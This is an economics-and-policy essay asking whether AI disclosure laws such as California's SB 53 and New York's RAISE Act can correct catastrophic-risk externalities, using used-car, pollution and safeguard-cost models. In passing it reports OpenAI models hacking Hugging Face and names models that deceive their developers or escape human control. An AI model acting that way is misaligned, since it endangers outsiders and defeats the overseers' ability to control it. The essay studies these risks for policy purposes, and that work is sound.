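# Is catastrophic AI risk an information problem or an externality that disclosure cannot fix?

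## Two kinds of market failure, and what AI disclosure laws require

Several American states have passed laws that make the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models publish how they assess and manage the risk of a catastrophe. California enacted the first, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. These laws rely on mandatory disclosure, which is a legal duty to reveal information to the public or a government office, without a duty to meet a safety standard. Disclosure is meant to lead people who know more about the risks to press developers to reduce them. It is unclear who those people would be, since many of those a catastrophe would harm have no dealings with the company that built the model.

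In a hypothetical case, someone with little training uses expert help from an AI model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. One of the people killed is a commuter who had never used the model, bought anything from its developer or owned its shares. The developer had published an accurate summary of the model's chemical-weapons risks before releasing the model. The commuter had no purchase to cancel or contract to renegotiate, so the summary could have saved her only if someone else had read it and made the developer act differently.

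### A used car and a factory's smoke

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not. The standard example, from a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, is the used car market. Suppose half the cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, half are bad and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will then offer about $7,000. Owners of sound cars who want at least $8,000 won't sell, so the share of bad cars rises and the price falls toward $4,000. An honest inspection report fixes most of this, because the buyer who reads it is the person who would have been stuck with a bad car, and can walk away or offer less.

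An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected in the price. Suppose a steelworks does $30 of damage per tonne to the health and property of people downwind, and a filter would cost $10 per tonne. Customers get the same steel either way, so they have no reason to pay the extra $10, and a steelworks that fits the filter loses sales to one that does not. This can be true even if everyone involved knows the exact figures. The steelworks will fit the filter once it is made to bear the $30 itself. Economists call this internalising the cost, because the firm then takes the damage into account in its decisions.

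AI risk plausibly involves both kinds of market failure, since developers know things about their models that customers and neighbours do not. A hypothetical safeguard shows how informing customers can still leave the externality in place. The safeguard costs the developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would cost outsiders (people who are neither the developer nor its customers or investors) $100 billion, and customers $2.5 billion. The safeguard therefore saves outsiders $2 billion a year on average and customers $50 million. Its benefits are about ten times its cost, but even perfectly informed customers would together pay only a quarter of that cost.

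Ronald Coase's 1960 article *The Problem of Social Cost* is the usual starting point for the idea that the outsiders could pay for the filter themselves. If bargaining cost nothing and the law said clearly who held which right, the steelworks and its neighbours would agree to install the filter whoever held the right. Neighbours with a right to clean air would refuse any payment below their $30 of damage, so the works would buy the $10 filter instead. Neighbours without that right would pay the $10 themselves to avoid losing $30. Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly, often too costly to happen. With AI, the outsiders might be most of a country's population, none of them knows who the victims will be, and each would rather let the others pay. Disclosure removes their ignorance of the danger, but not the difficulty of getting millions of people into one negotiation.

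Arthur Pigou had proposed a different remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to outsiders at the margin. In the safeguard example, the developer would owe $3 billion a year without the safeguard (3% of $100 billion) and $1 billion with it, so spending $200 million on the safeguard would cut its tax by $2 billion. The tax also depends on information, because the government would need to know the 3%, the 1% and the $100 billion before it could charge for the harm, though it would not need to know what the safeguard was or what it cost.

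### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, the date given in the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

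The statute has its own definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
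- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Investors' losses from a fall in share prices do not count as property damage. The definition covers outsiders and customers equally, and it would include the attack on the railway station if more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured. California's legislature thus targeted a harm that falls largely on outsiders and chose disclosure as the main tool against it.

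| What the developer must produce | Who must produce it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons |
| Basic transparency report: release date, intended uses, restrictions on use | All frontier developers | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model |
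| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public, in the same report | By the same release |
| Summary of risk assessments for models in use inside the company | Large frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |

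If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company.

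SB 53 contains no safety standard. The framework must describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, but the developer chooses them. It must also describe how the developer uses outside evaluators and how it assesses its safeguards before a release, but no official has to approve these descriptions. A developer could publish an honest estimate of a 3% yearly chance of disaster and still release the model if its framework allowed it. The developer's firm legal duties are to follow the framework, to report on time and to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

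The phrase "due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, and the conduct rule that the attorney general can enforce is a set of promises the developer wrote. Brookings commentary on the law therefore goes further than the text supports when it describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. Its observation that much of the law codifies practices large companies already claim to follow seems more accurate.

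SB 53's penalties are small compared with the sums at stake. Only the attorney general can sue for them, they apply only to large frontier developers, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. A developer that promised the $200 million safeguard in its framework and then dropped it without disclosing the change would save money unless a court found 200 violations a year. It could also drop the safeguard lawfully by amending the framework and publishing the change with a justification. The act gives victims of an attack no new claim to compensation, though it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged.

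Defenders of this approach do not generally present it as a complete answer. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. On this account, SB 53 produces the evidence for later policy. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a market-oriented think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should start with mandatory disclosure because detailed rules would fall behind the technology. If they are right, much of the protection for outsiders depends on what comes after disclosure.

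### The law's first year, and New York's version

The incident rules were tested within months, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, apparently because of how the statute defines a critical safety incident. Three of its four kinds of incident require that death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody will usually fall outside all four, even if it reveals a lot about what the model can do. The same incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, according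 to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, who warns that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). On November 18 the state government published recommendations that would go well beyond disclosure (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These are still proposals, and SB 53 remains a disclosure law in December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move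 quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes terms similar to California's, including the same computing and revenue thresholds, a published framework, transparency reports and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers must also register with a new state office. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New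 York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, as EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, also starts in 2027.

No federal statute overrides any of this so far. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI. But Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by November 4, 2026, according to a Chinese-language news report by 張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*. The same report describes an October council hearing in New York where representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk of catastrophic harm was, and mostly avoided saying whether their companies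 should be legally liable for it.

### Does the computing threshold still catch the leading models?

All three state laws depend on the 10^26 threshold. It comes from a 2023 Biden executive order, issued when no model on the market had crossed it, as Maldonado recounts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and worries that a rule meant for a few systems will cover many harmless ones.

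In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, according to a clarification on social media that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts this later training too, so those models still fall below its threshold.

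Anthropic probably remains covered. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's "most" leaves open that the company's largest models used more compute, and training one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But the main duties apply to each model separately. A developer must publish a transparency report for a new *frontier model*, and incident reports concern frontier models. A Claude model below the compute threshold triggers neither requirement, whatever it can do, although the whistleblower rules also cover a frontier developer's smaller models. Anthropic can still publish the same material voluntarily, as large developers did before SB 53, but the law would not require it.

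Nesov had earlier guessed that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, three times the legal threshold, but revised the guess sharply downward after Kaplan's article. The developer knew whether the disclosure law applied, but even a close observer outside the company could not tell.

The Institute for Law & AI warned California in 2025 that a compute threshold might come to cover models it shouldn't, miss models it should cover, or both. It said that more efficient training or distillation (building a small model from a larger one's outputs) could leave models that deserve coverage below the threshold. New York's original act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition with California's. The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, lets developers argue that a model above it is not among the most advanced,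 and allows the European Commission to change the number. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

For models the law does reach, the disclosed information helps people like the commuter only through somebody who receives it and has some hold over the developer. The candidates are:

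- customers, who can buy elsewhere or insist on better safeguards
- the developer itself, which would bear part of the loss from an accident, and its rivals, who can learn from what it publishes
- the wider public, through protest and bad publicity
- investors, who can sell their shares or press the management
- courts, which can order compensation after the harm
- lawmakers and regulators, who can tax the risk, set standards or stop a release

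## How disclosure works for buyers, and why it stops short of outsiders

Customers are well placed to act on what a developer publishes because they can buy from someone else. Economists built much of the theory of disclosure around buyers, starting with markets where buyers' ignorance is so damaging that most sellers would be better off if buyers were informed.

In the used car example, bad cars pushed out good ones. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that trade can stop altogether. To put the model in dollars, suppose that used cars are worth between nothing and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and that each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then change hands. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so nobody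 will pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the better cars leave the market, and the average car still on offer is worth only about $5,600 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

Everyone who loses out here wanted to trade. Buyers go without cars they would have valued, and owners keep cars they would rather sell. Akerlof makes a similar point about dishonesty, which harms people by driving away legitimate business as well as by cheating buyers out of their money. Reliable information would help both buyers and honest sellers.

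### Why sellers of good products reveal their quality

A seller with a good product would like to prove it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that when sellers can prove quality, even sellers of poor products end up revealing the truth under certain conditions.

Suppose five developers sell coding assistants that differ only in how often they leak customers' data. Informed customers would pay $100 a month for the safest, and $80, $60, $40 and $20 for the others. Customers can't see the leak rates, so they offer every developer the average, $60. The safest developer publishes an audit so that it can charge $100. The other four products are worth $50 on average, so the $80 developer publishes too. The average for the remaining three is $40, so the $60 developer publishes.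 The average then drops to $30, so the $40 developer publishes, and customers correctly conclude that the one developer without an audit has the leakiest product. Economists call this unravelling.

Disclosure to buyers doesn't depend on competition. Grossman imagines a single seller of boxes that could hold up to 100 apples, who may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Milgrom gets the same result with a salesman who can hide data but not falsify it. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best by showing everything.

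By this reasoning, a ban on lying is enough, and a duty to disclose adds nothing. Grossman draws that conclusion for cases where disclosure costs nothing, but says to treat it with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly. He also warns that broad duties can do harm, because sellers who fear lawsuits will publish so much that buyers struggle to find what matters.

### Why buyers may still need a mandate

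*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the research, lists eight assumptions behind the basic unravelling result. Several look doubtful for AI.

For disclosure to work, sellers must be able to prove their claims cheaply. Anyone can count apples, but only specialists with access to a model can find out whether it would help someone make a nerve agent. When disclosure is costly, only sellers whose products are above some level of quality will disclose. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller's product is mediocre or bad.

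For disclosure to work, sellers must also know the quality of their own products. The developers at the New York council hearing could not say how large the risk of a catastrophe was. If a developer publishes nothing about a risk, customers can't tell whether it found a problem or never looked. A disclosure mandate might even discourage developers from looking. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which firms gather less information when they must publish what they find. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects.

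Unravelling also needs buyers who draw the right conclusion from silence, and people seem to be bad at this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a game in which one player had private information and could reveal it or keep quiet. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least when they got no repeated feedback on their guesses. A business that uses an AI model gets daily feedback on its speed and accuracy but almost none on the chance of a rare disaster, so customers may stay too trusting about that risk.

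Buyers also have limited attention. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only some of the seller's data, the seller will show the most favourable items. If a developer has run 200 safety tests and its customer will read about ten, the customer sees the ten best results. A careful customer can infer that the other 190 were no better than the worst of those ten, but not how much worse they were.

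Finally, a whole industry may prefer not to disclose the risks of its products. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of whom wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others. A company that proved its brand was the least deadly would also have reminded smokers of the danger of smoking. AI developers could also be tempted to withhold information about catastrophic risks if disclosing it put customers off AI models in general.

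These gaps make a reasonable case for laws like SB 53, which go beyond the ban on lying that Grossman and Milgrom assume. Large developers must publish their risk summaries even when the results are unfavorable, so customers get some information they would not have known to ask for. Grossman concedes that a disclosure law appears useful in this situation, which he compares to buying a house that could have any number of hidden defects.

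Another of the eight assumptions, that buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality, matters more for outsiders. It is plausible when the improvement is better protection against leaks of the buyers' own data. But suppose the five developers' products are equally secure for customers and differ only in how easily a stranger could use them to make a nerve agent. Customers who care only about their own interests will pay $60 for any of the five. The safest developer gains nothing by proving its safety, so unravelling never begins, and customers can infer nothing from a developer's silence. Even if a mandate made all five developers disclose their risk figures, these customers would still pay $60 for any of the products.

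### The safeguard that informed customers won't pay for

The safeguard example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose disclosure works perfectly, so that every customer knows the odds with and without the safeguard, trusts the figures and can prove whether a developer uses it. Suppose also that the customers' $2.5 billion loss comes from their own use of the product, so that choosing a safer developer reduces their risk.

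| | Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | Expected yearly loss with it | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | $75 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Outsiders | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Everyone | $3.075 billion | $1.025 billion | $2.05 billion |

Customers will therefore pay at most $50 million of the $200 million cost. Without some other reason to act, the developer leaves the safeguard out, and society forgoes a net gain of $1.85 billion a year.

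Disclosure still raises what customers will pay for the safeguard. Those who had thought the product harmless would have paid nothing, and now they would pay up to $50 million. If a cheaper version cost $40 million, they would buy it, and outsiders would get $2 billion of protection for free.

More generally, let *d* be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident, *B* the loss to buyers if the accident happens, *O* the loss to outsiders, and *C* the yearly cost of the safeguard. Informed buyers will pay for it if

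*d* × *B* ≥ *C*

but society gains from it whenever

*d* × (*B* + *O*) > *C*.

Disclosure to buyers is therefore enough only when a safeguard's benefit to buyers covers its cost. In the example, buyers would pay for a safeguard that costs up to $50 million, but not for one that costs between $50 million and $2.05 billion, even though its total benefit would exceed its cost. They would pay only for safeguards whose total benefit is at least 41 times their cost.

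The $50 million limit assumes that customers care only about their average loss, but many businesses would pay extra to avoid a small chance of a very large loss. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) applies a standard formula for this to investments in AI. The formula subtracts a penalty for risk from the expected return. The penalty is the standard deviation (a measure of how widely outcomes vary) multiplied by a number for how strongly the firm dislikes risk. In the safeguard example, that number would have to be about 0.85 before customers would pay the full $200 million. Customers that cautious would pay nearly six times their average loss to eliminate the 3% risk, and might find insurance cheaper. The paper also notes that the expected return leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. Even a very cautious customer therefore counts only its own share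 of the $2.5 billion and leaves out the $100 billion.

### Customers who care about strangers

Real customers care at least a little about other people. Suppose the developer has 10 million customers. If they split the cost of the safeguard equally, each would pay $20 a year, get $5 of protection and save outsiders $200 in losses. That is a good deal for anyone who values preventing a dollar of a stranger's losses at 7.5 cents or more, which doesn't seem like much to ask.

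But customers don't decide together, so each can want the safeguard and still have little reason to pay for it. If few others are willing to pay extra, the developer can't afford the safeguard, and one generous customer has no effect on the risk. If plenty of others are willing, the developer can afford it without that customer, who can save $15 overall by switching to a cheaper rival without making strangers less safe. One person's choice matters only in the unlikely case that the developer is right at break-even.

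James Miller, an economist who has written a free-market textbook, illustrates this free-rider problem with a noisy bakery in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*. Shoppers might all prefer quieter bakeries in their town, but one person's purchase makes no noticeable difference to the noise, so they buy from the bakery that spends nothing on reducing noise and charges less. Miller also doubts that a whole city could bargain with a polluter, and thinks AI is a harder case because its risks are global, long-term and disputed.

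The essay is about human extinction, which is far beyond SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Miller argues that the market could fail to prevent extinction even though it would kill the customers too, and so might not seem to be an externality. Competition could keep everyone involved pushing humanity toward extinction, even if they knew they were doing so and were willing to give up a good deal of wealth to lower the risk. A customer who cancels a subscription gives up all the benefits of the product and barely changes the odds of survival. If Miller is right, better information is not enough to save even the people who would be among the victims, unless it also helps them act together.

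Boycotts are one way for buyers to act together, but a formal model suggests that they need a lot of goodwill to work. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) studies companies that harm outsiders in a world where some people care about how their decisions affect others. It finds that boycotts and selling shares don't achieve the best outcome for society unless everybody is "significantly socially responsible". Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Exit vs. Voice*, calls such tactics "not very effective". Votes by investors do much better in the model. One difficulty with boycotts is that conscientious customers who leave an AI developer bear the full inconvenience themselves, while the developer can cut its prices and replace them with people who care less.

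Customer altruism probably helps most when a safeguard is cheap or its value to customers nearly covers its cost. If the safeguard cost $55 million a year, its value to the 10 million customers would fall short of that by only 50 cents each, and some might not notice the difference. At $200 million, each customer would have to pay $15 a year more than the safeguard is worth to them, and rivals could offer to let them keep that money.

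### Customers with something of their own to lose

Large companies are more likely to benefit from disclosure, because they buy enough to negotiate terms and can hire people to read a risk assessment. According to Tomei and colleagues, big companies already treat AI risk as a business risk, and their uncertainty about it is a major barrier to adoption. Some AI providers have responded by offering unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses or legal costs. Tomei and colleagues want insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks to help govern AI alongside regulation, and they think standardised disclosure would make all four work better. They don't claim markets alone can adequately protect society.

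An indemnity works much like the warranties in Grossman's paper. When a seller can't cheaply prove that a product is good, it can promise to pay if the product fails. But a buyer with a complete warranty no longer needs to care about quality. In the safeguard example, a fully indemnified customer would pay nothing extra for the safeguard, because the developer bears the customers' losses. The developer would save $50 million a year in expected payouts by installing the safeguard, which would still leave it $150 million short of its cost. The indemnity makes the developer pay for its customers' losses, but not for anyone else's.

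Lawsuits can give customers a financial reason to count some of the losses of outsiders, who never dealt with the developer. If a hospital's AI system injures patients, or a bank's AI agent loses its clients' savings, the victims may sue the hospital or the bank. In the safeguard example, customers would pay the full $200 million if they expected to owe outsiders at least $7.5 billion, or 7.5% of the outsiders' losses. This is the same percentage as for altruistic customers, because the calculation doesn't depend on why customers count the harm.

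This works best for harm that a customer causes through its own use of a model, and only up to what that customer can pay. It does little about the attack on the railway station, where the customer at fault was the attacker. The developer's other customers did nothing wrong, so the commuter's family would have no claim against them. Fear of being attacked is also a weak motive for choosing a safer model. Hugging Face, for example, could not have kept OpenAI's models out by using a safer model from another developer.

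Governments are unusual customers because the outsiders include their own citizens. A government department could refuse to buy from any developer that lacked the safeguard, even if the department gained nothing from the safeguard as a user. That would be public policy carried out through purchasing, and it would depend more on officials wanting to protect the public than on their needs as users.

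Some safeguards protect both customers and outsiders. Attackers can trick AI agents with instructions hidden in a web page or an email. A defence against this protects a customer's files every day, and also makes it harder for an attacker to use a power company's agents to attack the grid. If the $200 million safeguard also spared customers $150 million a year in everyday errors and break-ins, they would pay for it in full even if they considered only their own losses.

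Other safeguards make a product worse for the people who buy it. A model that refuses questions about dangerous chemicals will sometimes refuse a legitimate chemist, and lengthy testing delays a product that customers want now. If these problems cost customers $30 million a year, customers would pay only $20 million for the safeguard. Some customers may use SB 53's transparency reports to find the developer with the fewest restrictions.

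Disclosure can also shift a developer's effort from one kind of safety to another. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which firms that must reveal one aspect of quality invest in it and cut back on others. Some hospitals that had to publish their patients' results appear to have improved their scores by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI developer with a fixed safety budget might similarly spend more on the disclosed qualities its customers look at, such as resistance to data theft, and less on keeping its models from helping with weapons.

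Buyer pressure therefore depends on how much customers stand to lose, and on whether they can protect themselves by choosing a safer supplier.

| Harm | What customers stand to lose | Does a safer supplier protect the customer? | Likely effect of informed buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent leaks or destroys a company's records, including its clients' data | Their own data, their clients' trust and the cost of lawsuits | Yes | Strong |
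| An attacker takes over the AI agents that run a power or water company | Revenue, repairs and some legal claims, but usually less than the public loses | Largely | Useful, up to the company's own losses |
| A developer's model breaks into an unrelated company | Little, unless they happen to be the target | No | Weak |
| Someone uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon | Very little beyond what they would lose as members of the public | No | Weak, or harmful if customers dislike the restrictions |
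| A model escapes human control and endangers everyone | Possibly their lives | Hardly, because one purchase barely changes the odds | Weak, because of free riding |

Buyers can do the most about failures in products they run themselves. Some of these could be catastrophic in SB 53's sense, such as an attack through a power company's own AI agents. But the law also covers weapons, autonomous attacks on strangers and models that evade control, and even a well-informed customer has little to gain by paying for more safety against those. In the safeguard example, customers' payments fall $150 million a year short of the safeguard's cost, and the developer would cover the gap out of self-interest only if it expected the accident to cost the company itself at least $7.5 billion.

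## How much of the risk developers bear, and what rivals learn from disclosure

A developer has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. The company could face lawsuits, hostile laws and the loss of its best staff, and a large enough catastrophe would kill the people who run it. If developers already bear most of the risk, accurate information may do more to protect outsiders than a tax or a safety standard.

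In June 2024, Matthew Barnett commented on *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The post introduced a guide for philanthropists that compared AI companies to chemical companies polluting rivers. Barnett objected that an extinction-level disaster would kill AI developers too, so it was unclear why they would race toward one if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. He thought the main danger was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict the results of using AI widely for a long time.

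Barnett gave a fuller version of this argument in May 2025, in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the smartest humans at nearly everything. Barnett wrote that developers can't leave others to bear the harm of extinction, as a factory can when it dumps waste in a river, because they would die too. He added that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also reach nearly everyone. He drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a single planner weighs faster growth against a one-time risk of extinction. On this view, AI companies that seem to be racing simply disagree with their critics about how large the benefits and risks are.

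### One life against eight billion

A simple formula shows how much of an extinction risk a decision-maker would count. Let *W* be the value they put on their own life, so that they would pay *pW* to avoid a small chance *p* of dying. If they care only about themselves, they will accept that chance of a disaster that kills everyone whenever their private gain *G* is large enough that

*G* > *pW*

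If *N* people would die and each values their life equally, the cost to society is

*pWN*.

Suppose *W* is $10 million and *N* is 8 billion. A 1% risk of extinction costs the decision-maker $100,000 and the world $800 trillion, so someone who expects to make $1 million from a release will go ahead. A billionaire might value their own life a thousand times as highly, but the risk would still cost them only $100 million. If a company's 10,000 employees and investors stand to lose their lives and $500 billion in shares, the same risk costs them $6 billion in total, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost to the world.

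This calculation leaves out Barnett's point about shared benefits. If a successful release is worth *g* to every person alive, the developer accepts the risk when *g* > *pW*, and society accepts it when *gN* > *pWN*, which is the same condition because *N* cancels out. With *g* at $100,000, both would accept a risk of up to 1%. But an executive who would also make $900,000 from company shares would accept up to 10%. The number of potential victims therefore matters less than how much more the developer gains than other people do. That difference is probably large for the founders of a leading AI company, who stand to gain great wealth and influence.

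Concern for others could close the gap, but few people's concern grows in proportion to the number of strangers at risk. If it did, someone who valued each stranger's life at a millionth of their own would treat extinction as 8,000 times worse than their own death, and a 1% risk of it would cost them about $800 million. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Katja Grace describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it is the one that threatens humanity. This person values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as their own career, so a 1% chance of losing it matters less to them than a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would damage their career more than that.

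Developers bear even less of the risk when the harm comes late. Grace expects that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decisions that caused it, when the people who made them have already enjoyed the rewards. Future generations can't bargain with anyone today. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh names costs to later generations as one reason markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction.

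### Disasters that spare the developer

Barnett's argument is about extinction, but SB 53's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, and most disasters of that size would leave the developer's staff unharmed. In the safeguard example, the $100 billion loss to outsiders could represent 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each. If the victims are random among about 340 million Americans, the safeguard lowers an executive's yearly chance of being one of them by about one in 1.7 million. That reduction is worth about $6 a year to the executive, while the safeguard costs $200 million.

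The company could lose much more than its executives could. The $7.5 billion loss that would persuade it to cover the customers' $150 million shortfall is only 1.5% of the value of a company worth $500 billion. A catastrophe could easily cost that much, but a nerve agent attack in a railway station would destroy none of the developer's property. The developer would lose money only if customers left, courts awarded damages, lawmakers reacted, or investors expected any of these things to happen.

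### Developers who misjudge the risk

Better information can help when a developer underestimates the risk, because the developer may be acting against its own interests. But there is no mistake to correct when a developer knows the risk and goes ahead because others will bear it.

Suppose the accident would cost the developer $20 billion of its own money. The safeguard would then save it an average of $400 million a year, far more than the $150 million it would have to pay. But if the developer thinks the risks are a tenth of their real size, 0.3% without the safeguard and 0.1% with it, it expects to save only $40 million and leaves the safeguard out. An outside evaluator who corrects the estimate can persuade the developer to install it, giving outsiders $2 billion of protection a year without any tax. If the accident would cost the developer only $5 billion, however, the safeguard would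 save it just $100 million a year, which is less than it would have to pay, so correcting the estimate would not change its decision.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing at OpenAI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, warn that overconfident companies may invest too little in safety. Such overconfidence is plausible because neural networks are hard to interpret, and even their developers struggle to predict how they will fail. Askell and her coauthors also note that companies won't treat a disaster as an externality if it harms them or their customers, though they may still give it too little weight.

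Competition can give the most optimistic developer more influence than the others. Suppose a risk is really 3%, and five developers estimate it at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The average is right, but the developer that estimates 1% is likely to release first, and outsiders then face the risk whatever the other four think. Outside scrutiny is most useful if it reaches that developer.

The externality can also cause some of the ignorance about risk. If outsiders would bear nearly all of the loss, a developer gains little by finding out how large the risk is, and a bad result might delay a profitable release. The developer may therefore investigate less thoroughly than it would if it bore all the losses itself. A law that makes it publish a summary of its assessments doesn't ensure that they are good, but rivals' engineers are among the few people who can spot a weak test, and they have a commercial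 reason to point one out.

Barnett notes that his two diagnoses lead to different policies. A large externality might call for a tax or similar regulation, while ignorance calls for research into how AI will affect the world. SB 53 suits the diagnosis of ignorance better.

The developers on the Manhattan Project were exposed to the risks of their own technology. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). The team showed that the danger was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues stayed worried until the first bomb test. The government continued partly because it didn't know how close Germany was to a bomb.

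### When each developer fears being overtaken

Askell and colleagues describe AI safety as a possible collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. Careful testing takes time and money, so a company that tests less can get ahead. If being first to market brings a lasting advantage, its rivals then have a reason to test less too. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and think drug companies mostly avoid one because regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe products expensive. They also admit that being first may not matter much in AI, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes.

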